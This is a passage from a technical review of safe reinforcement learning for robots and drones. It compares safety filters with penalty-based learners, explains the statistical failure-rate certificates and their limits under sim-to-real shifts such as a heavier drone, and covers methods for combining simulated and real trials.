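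The policies trained with the filter had the same problem on the running tasks. With the margin used in training, the Walker robot broke its speed limit in about 80% of episodes, and switching the filter off made almost no difference. Larger margins reduced this to 0.1%, but Walker's reward fell from 2,546 to 318. HalfCheetah's reward also fell, from 2,710 to 1,878. Training with a simple penalty worked better for these robots. Without any filter, 8 of the 10 running policies trained this way passed, with an average reward of 2,716.

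The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately, not to all 114 together. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 120 policies would reduce the number of failures allowed in 300 episodes from 8 to 3. Most of the certified policies would probably still pass, because the average failure rate in further tests was at most 0.5% in every group with a filter.

These further tests used 200 episodes per policy. The worst certified policy trained with a filter failed in 4.0% of its episodes. This is consistent with its certificate, although those 200 episodes alone would only give an upper bound of about 7% on its p. All these results are for the simulator's normal conditions, not for a drone with a changed mass or delayed controls.

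### A corridor and a filter that looks one step ahead

On most of the control tasks, which limits the filter protects affects the comparison. Kushwaha and Biron therefore added two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium in which the filter covered every limit that counted. They fixed the design before training any policies for these two tasks.

In Point Circle 2, a small robot circles inside a square. Neither filtered learner had a violation in 250 episodes, so the average p for each is at most 1.2%. All ten policies received certificates. SAC-Lagrangian failed in 11.2% of episodes and the penalty method in 3.2%. Both methods earned somewhat more reward than filtered SAC (41 and 38, compared with 35), partly in the episodes that failed.

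In Point Run 0, the robot runs along a corridor, and the filter did badly:

| Method | Episodes with a violation | Reward | Policies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered SAC | 26.4% | 838 | 0 of 5 |
| Filtered PPO | 10.4% | 701 | 3 of 5 |
| SAC | 66.8% | 846 | 0 of 5 |
| SAC with penalty | 6.0% | 116 | 2 of 5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 16.4% | 834 | 1 of 5 |

This robot can push only in the direction it faces, so to avoid a wall it must turn before it pushes. The filter checks only the next step, and by the time it detects a problem, there may be no action that solves it. Filtered SAC had no such action on 10.6% of steps. A larger margin does not help, because it makes the filter's condition harder to meet.

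The researchers could check for this before training by dividing the largest change the motors can make in one step by the filter's margin. A ratio below 2 is a warning. The ratio was 0.91 in the corridor and 1.38 in the square, so the check gave a warning on both tasks, although the filter failed on only one.

### Filters that look further ahead

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, tested a filter that avoids the one-step problem. A simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium had to reach a goal among pillars, or circle quickly inside a wall. Before each action, the filter simulated that action followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy. It allowed the action only if the backup policy could stop the car without a collision. A second filter instead used a neural network's estimate of how safe the state was.

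Over five seeds, the car had no violations while learning either task with the simulating filter. With the neural estimate it had some, but fewer than with unfiltered SAC or with CPO, the constrained algorithm from the earlier tests of worst-case costs. Both filtered learners finished with at least as much reward as the others.

Oh and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. If episodes last at most 1,000 steps, the five runs on each task contained at least 500 episodes for the goal and 750 for the circle. If there were no violations, the upper bound on the average p over training would be 0.6% for the goal and 0.4% for the circle. The policy changed throughout training, so neither bound applies to the finished policy.

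Some details of the comparison favored the filters:

- The backup policy trained for two million steps beforehand, which is 13 to 20 times the budget for learning the task. The count of violations does not include that period.
- The simulating filter could look ahead in the simulator used for the test, so it had in effect a perfect model.
- The researchers chose the threshold for the neural filter by comparing the reward and violations of several settings, then reported the best.
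- CPO learns slowly, and its reward on the goal task eventually matched that of the other methods. It also had a smaller neural network, with 64 units per layer instead of 256, although the paper describes model capacity as identical across methods.

The results show that looking ahead with an accurate simulator can prevent violations during learning. They provide less evidence about how constrained learning compares with filtering when both have the same information.

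### Whether a filter holds learning back

Oh and colleagues also prove that a filter need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually earn. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The robot can then take any safe action and no unsafe ones, so the best policy with the filter earns the same reward as the best policy that never fails.

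If the filter also blocks safe actions, the policy has fewer choices and the theorem no longer applies. This happened with the running robots, whose large margins ruled out fast movement that was permitted. A perfect filter also cannot exist if the disturbances are unbounded.

The theorem does not cover how quickly a policy learns, and in practice a filter can prevent learning altogether. Kushwaha and Biron found that 4 of 10 cart-pole runs with an early version of their method never learned the task. Rewards in those runs stayed between 8 and 32, while the other runs reached about 136. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible actions to the same action. Those actions all produced identical results, so the learner had no basis for choosing among them. Its estimate of an action's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a successful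 run.

A small penalty on the filter's corrections solved the problem. The penalty grew with the size of the correction, so the learner could improve by making proposals that needed less correction. All four runs then reached rewards of 134 to 137 without violations. The penalty that raised rewards in the tests by Krasowski and colleagues was a fixed amount for each intervention, so it discouraged unsafe proposals without favoring those that needed smaller corrections.

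Training with the penalty also made some policies safer without the filter. With the filter switched off, the quadrotor policies broke a protected limit in at most 2.1% of episodes on any task, averaged over seeds. The cart-pole policies still failed in 15% to 30% of episodes without it.

### Learned and model-based predictive filters

The predictive filters of Wabersich and colleagues use a model to search for a safe plan at every step. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of that search but learn its constraints by trial and error. A conventional filter for a linear system solves this problem:

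minimize ‖û − u₀‖² subject to Hy + b ≥ 0

Here û is the proposed action, y is the planned sequence of actions and u₀ is the first of them. The matrix H and the vector b normally come from the equations of motion and the limits. Yin and colleagues instead use PPO to adjust H and the formula for b. The learner gains reward for leaving actions unchanged and loses it for violations. The filter runs a fixed number of solver steps, and about ten are usually enough, so it needs little computing time.

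In the reported tests, the learned filter was safer than conventional predictive filters, changed the proposed actions less and took less computation. It also outperformed filters made from ordinary neural networks. With an exact model, no disturbances and enough time to solve its optimization problem, a conventional filter that starts with a safe plan never breaks a limit. A learned filter can be safer only when one of those conditions fails, so the safety result must depend on the test conditions.

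The filter's form also makes it possible to prove safety after training. A computer searches for the state and proposed action that would take the system furthest outside a chosen safe set after one step. If the system stays inside the set even in this worst case, it can never leave. Although the filter learns without a model, the designer needs the matrices of the linear system for this proof. The proof also assumes that the solver finds the exact solution, which may take more than the ten or so iterations the filter uses to stay fast.

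### Which methods the comparisons favor

These comparisons can be faulted for giving filters information or data that cost-based learners lack. Krasowski and colleagues supplied equations and disturbance limits, and Oh and colleagues supplied a simulator for looking ahead. Kushwaha and Biron learned their models from 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps per system, which they collected with an already trained SAC policy for every system except the cart-pole. The training budgets they compare don't include this preparation. Because the filter is built after the SAC policy is trained, it can't prevent violations during that training, which is a problem if they would damage a real robot.

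They reply that cost-based methods need tuning for each task. They multiplied the penalty by 0.1 and by 10 and repeated the tests. The small penalty worked well on the quadrotors but left failures in 26% and 56% of cart-pole episodes. The large one removed the cart-pole failures with almost no loss of reward, but it cut the reward on the quadrotor tasks by 44% to 61%. No single setting worked well on every task, whereas filtered SAC used the same penalty on corrections throughout.

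This shows that an untuned penalty is risky, but not that a tuned penalty is worse than a filter. With the large penalty, the cart-pole policies had no recorded failures and a reward of 135 on both tasks, compared with 136 for filtered SAC. A designer who can train and test several versions could get much the same result without a model.

Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their method moves the tuning into the choice of protected limits and margins. They consider this an improvement because the designer states explicitly what the filter protects and can test it. Their argument is reasonable for tasks like the cart-pole, where the filter can enforce the limits that matter, but weaker when important limits are hard to enforce one step at a time.

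Adding more limits to the filter does not always work. On the three-dimensional path-following task, adding two rotation angles to the filter's protected limits reduced the share of steps that broke any limit from 12.6% to 8.1%, and lowered the reward from 213 to 200. In a separate version that added forward speed and rotation about the vertical axis, the policies broke a protected limit in 20.8% of episodes.

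The study also put control methods without learning at a disadvantage. It tested a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that trades off error against effort, with default settings and no mechanism for respecting limits. When holding the cart-pole steady, the regulator earned as much reward as filtered SAC but failed in 4 of 50 episodes. It did much worse on the other tasks, where the system moves far from the point at which the controller's linear model is accurate. The study did not include a predictive controller that plans within the limits, like the one that did well in the 2021 comparison, so it does not show whether learning was necessary on these tasks.

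## When the deployed system differs from the tested one

The certificates in the last section apply to simulated machines in normal condition. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests on the three-dimensional quadrotor, the filtered SAC policies had no protected violations in 250 normal episodes per task, but had one in every episode when the quadrotor was 5% heavier. The certificates are still correct for the drone at its normal weight, but the added weight changed the failure probability p, so they don't bound it for the heavier drone.

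### What a rollout certificate covers

The exact binomial bound requires the test rollouts and the future episode to have the same probability of failure. That probability depends on the distributions of start states and disturbances, the dynamics and the policy. A certificate therefore stops applying if the drone starts closer to the ground than it did in the tests, flies in stronger gusts, carries a heavier battery or receives new software.

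The policy here includes the safety filter and its settings. Kushwaha and Biron note that a margin must stop adapting before the tests begin, and that their certificates do not cover training or any later update.

### How far the failure probability can move

The *total-variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Failure is an event, so if TV is the distance between the distributions of tested and real episodes,

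p(real) ≤ p(tested) + TV

A certificate for ε in the simulator becomes a certificate for ε + TV in reality, with the same confidence.

Nobody can easily measure the distance between whole episodes, but a designer may be able to bound the difference in a single step. Suppose that from every state, the real and simulated distributions of the next state are at most d apart, and that the start states have the same distribution. Imagine the real and simulated drones flying side by side. As long as they are in the same state, it is possible to link their random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − d. They then stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᴴ. One can fail without the other only if they separate, so

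TV ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ ≤ Hd

*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves both bounds under mild conditions. With d = 0.001 and 200 steps, the simpler bound Hd is 0.2 and the sharper one is 0.181. A drone with a certified failure probability of 1% in the simulator could therefore fail in up to 19% of real flights. A difference in the start states would raise this limit.

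The sharper bound can be exact. If a simulator omits a rotor fault that occurs with probability 0.001 per step and always causes a safety violation, a drone with no violations in simulation will have one in 18.1% of real 200-step flights.

For other errors, the bound is far too pessimistic. Suppose simulated gusts change the drone's height with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, and in reality a steady wind also pushes the drone down 0.025 mm per step. The per-step distance is again 0.001, but the distance between the two sequences of 200 gusts is only about 0.014.

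The per-step distance d is also hard to establish. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) uses total variation to compare a learned model with the true dynamics, and bounds it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence using Pinsker's inequality, d ≤ √(KL/2). Guaranteeing d = 0.001 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.000002. Without noise, the distance is 1 even if the simulated and real drones differ only slightly after one step.

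*SPiDR* (2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the simulated and real next states are, so a small error in mass gives a small distance. Its bound depends mainly on how much the next state varies across a set of randomized simulators. However, a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself bound the change in p. For example, heights of 1.001 and 0.999 metres are 2 mm apart, but one is safe and the other is a violation.

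A designer can allow for later changes in the system by certifying a risk below the allowed limit. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* applies this idea to a running controller. If the allowed risk is 5% and the certified risk is 1%, the certificate stays in use until the upper bound on the increase in risk since certification exceeds four percentage points.

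### Changing the drone on purpose

Testers can also measure failures directly in changed systems. Kushwaha and Biron ran each trained policy, without retraining it, for 20 simulated episodes under each of five changes: a one-step delay in its actions, a constant offset in its actions, a 5% heavier drone, a 5% lighter drone, and a constant downward force equal to 3% of the drone's weight. The table gives the percentage of episodes that broke a protected limit, averaged over five policies per method.

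| Task | Method | Normal | Delay | Offset | 5% heavier | 5% lighter | Downward force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, follow a path | Filtered SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2D, follow a path | SAC with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2D, follow a path | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 2 |
| 3D, hold steady | Filtered SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| 3D, hold steady | SAC with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
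| 3D, hold steady | SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D, follow a path | Filtered SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D, follow a path | SAC with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 16 |
| 3D, follow a path | SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three methods failed on the 3D tasks in normal conditions, so only the tests under changed conditions showed differences between them. No method was best under every change. The penalty learner did best with extra weight but was the only one to fail often under the downward force. Filtered SAC was the only one to fail often with a lighter drone. Zero failures under changed conditions is weaker evidence than zero failures in normal conditions. With 100 episodes, it gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the average p of the five policies and 13.9% on the p of any one policy.

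The extra weight matters so much because these drones have little spare thrust. Their motors can only vary thrust by 10% above or below what a normal drone needs to hover, so 5% more weight uses half of the upward range.

Kushwaha and Biron checked whether the filter's learned model caused the failures by replacing it with the simulator's own equations for the normal drone. This made the filter's one-step predictions 10 to 1,000 times more accurate in normal conditions, but the heavier drone still broke the height limit in every 3D episode. The exact model clearly helped only when the lighter drone had to hold steady, cutting failures from 26% to 4%. It did not help with delays on the cart-pole either. With a one-step delay, the filtered policies using the exact model failed in 93% and 100% of episodes on the two tasks, and the SAC-based learners without a filter failed in 77% to 100%.

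The researchers conclude that the change in the drone and its limited thrust caused the failures, not the learned model. There is strong evidence that the learned model was not the cause, but the thrust limit can't fully explain the failures. With the same motors, the penalty learner kept the heavier drone within its protected limits in 35% of episodes when holding steady and 27% when following a path.

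For filtered SAC, making the drone only 5% heavier raised the average p from at most 1.2% to at least 97%. The total-variation distance between the distributions of episodes with the normal and heavier drones must therefore be about 0.96 or more.

### Testing a mixture of conditions

A certificate can cover changed conditions if the test episodes include them. Kushwaha and Biron repeated their certification, drawing each episode's condition at random from the normal one and the five changed ones. At a 5% risk level and 95% confidence, 19 of the 20 filtered SAC policies for the quadrotor passed.

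Most of the 3D policies needed margins two to eight times as large as the original. The larger margins reduced failures under the mixture from 19.3% to 1.0%, and slightly raised the average reward because fewer episodes failed. They also kept most of the heavier drones above the height limit, so the original margin was too small for that condition. No margin passed on the cart-pole, because the delay alone made about a third of the mixed episodes unsafe.

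But the mixture's failure probability is an average:

p(mixture) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆

Here wᵢ is the share of episodes under condition i, and pᵢ is the failure probability there. If six conditions have equal shares, a drone that never fails in five of them and fails 30% of the time in the sixth has a mixture p of 5%. Something similar but milder happened with the certified margins, where heavier 3D drones still failed in up to 16% of episodes, which adds only 2.7 percentage points to the average. An operator whose drone always carries 5% extra weight would face that failure rate of up to 16%.

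Guaranteeing p ≤ 5% in every condition from the mixture alone would require a bound of 0.83% on the mixture's failure probability, which takes 358 episodes without a failure. Testing the six conditions separately takes slightly fewer, 59 failure-free episodes each or 354 in all, and also shows which condition is unsafe, but each condition must pass its own test.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real runs

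Simulated runs are cheap but possibly biased, while real runs are unbiased but expensive. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them by repeating each of n real runs in the simulator, under the same starting conditions, and adding N further simulations:

estimate of p = (share of the N simulations that fail) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Yᵢ is 1 if real run i fails and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is defined the same way for the matching simulated run. The second term estimates the simulator's bias.

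Suppose the drone fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated flights. It then makes 100 real flights, and five fail. When those same 100 flights are simulated, three fail. The correction is (5 − 3)/100, or 2%, and adding it to the simulated failure rate gives an estimate of 4%. If the three simulated failures occur on flights that also failed in reality, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the real flights alone. Reaching 1.4 points without simulation would take about 240 real flights. If the three simulated failures all occur on flights that were safe in reality, the standard error rises to 2.8 points, so the estimate is less precise than one from the real flights alone.

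In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used this approach to evaluate policies for a real robot arm. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, giving partial credit for a successful grasp. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the average 90% confidence interval for the mean score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method used over 25% fewer real trials than would have been needed to get an interval that narrow without simulation.

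The number of trials saved depended on how well the simulator predicted individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy. For a second policy, it was 0.59 with one set of starting positions, where over 20% of trials were saved, and about −0.05 with another, where none were. The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiment they came from a separate online collection, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

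*Control variates* are a closely related method that multiplies every simulated result by a coefficient, so that a poor simulator has less influence. With the best coefficient, the variance relative to real runs alone is

1 − ρ²N/(N + n)

where ρ is the correlation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied this to a self-driving car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections. With 138 paired episodes and 781 extra simulations, the variance fell by 83%, and real driving alone would have needed 807 episodes to match it. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations barely helped. A learned correction to the simulator's output raised the correlation to 0.62, but some of the paired runs went into learning it, and the variance still fell by only about 6%. *X4Val* (2026) extends control variates to real and simulated runs that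 do not come in pairs.

These methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues warn that an average can hide unreliable behaviour in particular conditions. The methods' confidence intervals also rely on an estimated variance, and Badithela and colleagues found that this could make the intervals miss the true mean too often.

For rare failures, simulations cannot replace real runs in a certificate. Suppose 60 real flights and their simulated counterparts all end safely. If a fault missing from the simulator caused failures in just under 4.9% of real flights, all 60 would still end safely more than 5% of the time. A million more simulations would not reveal the fault. Without assumptions about the simulator's errors, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate therefore cannot be lower than 4.9%, the same as for the 60 real flights alone.

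### Hardware trials on a humanoid and a drone

In their November 2026 paper, Mestres and colleagues ran policies trained only in simulation on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They report that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, and they present the hardware results in pictures and video. They don't say how many hardware trials they ran or how many failed, so readers can't estimate a failure rate from these results. The violation rates they plot come from simulation, over five training seeds.

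The demonstrations show that the policies can work on real robots, which is a substantial result for a walking humanoid. But at 95% confidence, a single clean run only bounds the failure probability p at 95%, and ten clean runs bound it at 26%. The researchers trained for a failure probability per ten-second episode of at most 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. Confirming these targets at the same confidence level would take 29 clean humanoid runs and 59 clean drone flights, or about five and ten minutes of operation, not counting resets.

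Mestres and colleagues varied the simulators during training to prepare the policies for the real robots. The humanoid was trained with random pushes, friction and sensor errors, and the drone with changes in thrust, drag and delays. This is sensible, but it means the simulated violation rate is an average over many versions of the robot. The real robot, like the heavier quadrotor, may violate the constraints more often than most of those versions.

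*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) also evaluates a G1 humanoid, combining real trials with results from several simulators to compute statistical bounds on how accurately the robot follows commands. On nearly all the paper's tasks, its method gave tighter bounds than every alternative except an ordinary t-test, which was sometimes narrower but has no coverage guarantee. These bounds apply to average performance, so they don't limit p either.

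### What to retest after an update

A policy update changes which states the robot visits, so any certificate based on rollouts of the old policy no longer applies. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), engineers should test the policy together with the processing of its observations, the interface that carries out its actions, the monitor and the backup controller. Even an unchanged neural network can need new tests if the controller settings change. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) argues that two robots with the same network but different controller settings have different policies, because the same output can produce a different movement.

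Some safety evidence remains valid after a policy update. A barrier filter's proven bound can cover every policy whose actions pass through the filter, so the bound still holds if the filter, the dynamics and the disturbances stay the same. A margin calibrated on the old policy's data is not guaranteed to hold for the new one, as the quadrotor margins described earlier showed.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which component versions each safety check used and marking the check as out of date when one of them changes. It also recommends keeping a set of regression tests to rerun after hardware changes, such as a new gripper, because a better average can hide new failures. For example, the improved Go2 system of He and colleagues failed in 335 runs that the original policy had completed.

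Testing a new policy on a real robot exposes the robot to that policy's mistakes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid this by reusing real runs of the old policy. Their method, Dejavu, uses importance sampling. It multiplies the cost at each step by the product of the ratios

ρₜ = (new policy's probability of the action taken)/(old policy's probability of it)

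for all steps up to that one. The average of these weighted costs over the old policy's runs equals the new policy's expected cost in the real environment. The dynamics cancel, so an inaccurate simulator makes good candidates harder to find but does not invalidate the test.

Dejavu deploys the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the budget. To cover an unlimited series of updates, it divides one allowance for error among all the tests. In the simplest version, with an allowance of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%. The full version also passes the allowance from successful tests on to later ones. If the first policy is safe, the probability that any deployed policy exceeds the budget is at most 5%.

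The new policy must stay close to the old one, because importance weights can become very large over long episodes. Dejavu assumes a known limit on the weights and cuts off any that exceed it. When weights are cut off, the method underestimates the cost and may accept an unsafe policy. Testers can check for this by testing whether the average weight after the cut is still 1.

The guarantee also holds only if the real environment has not changed, so it does not cover a new battery or a different site. Like most safe-RL guarantees, it limits expected discounted cost. Turning it into a limit on p requires a much smaller budget and a correction for discounting, as it does for the constraints used in training.
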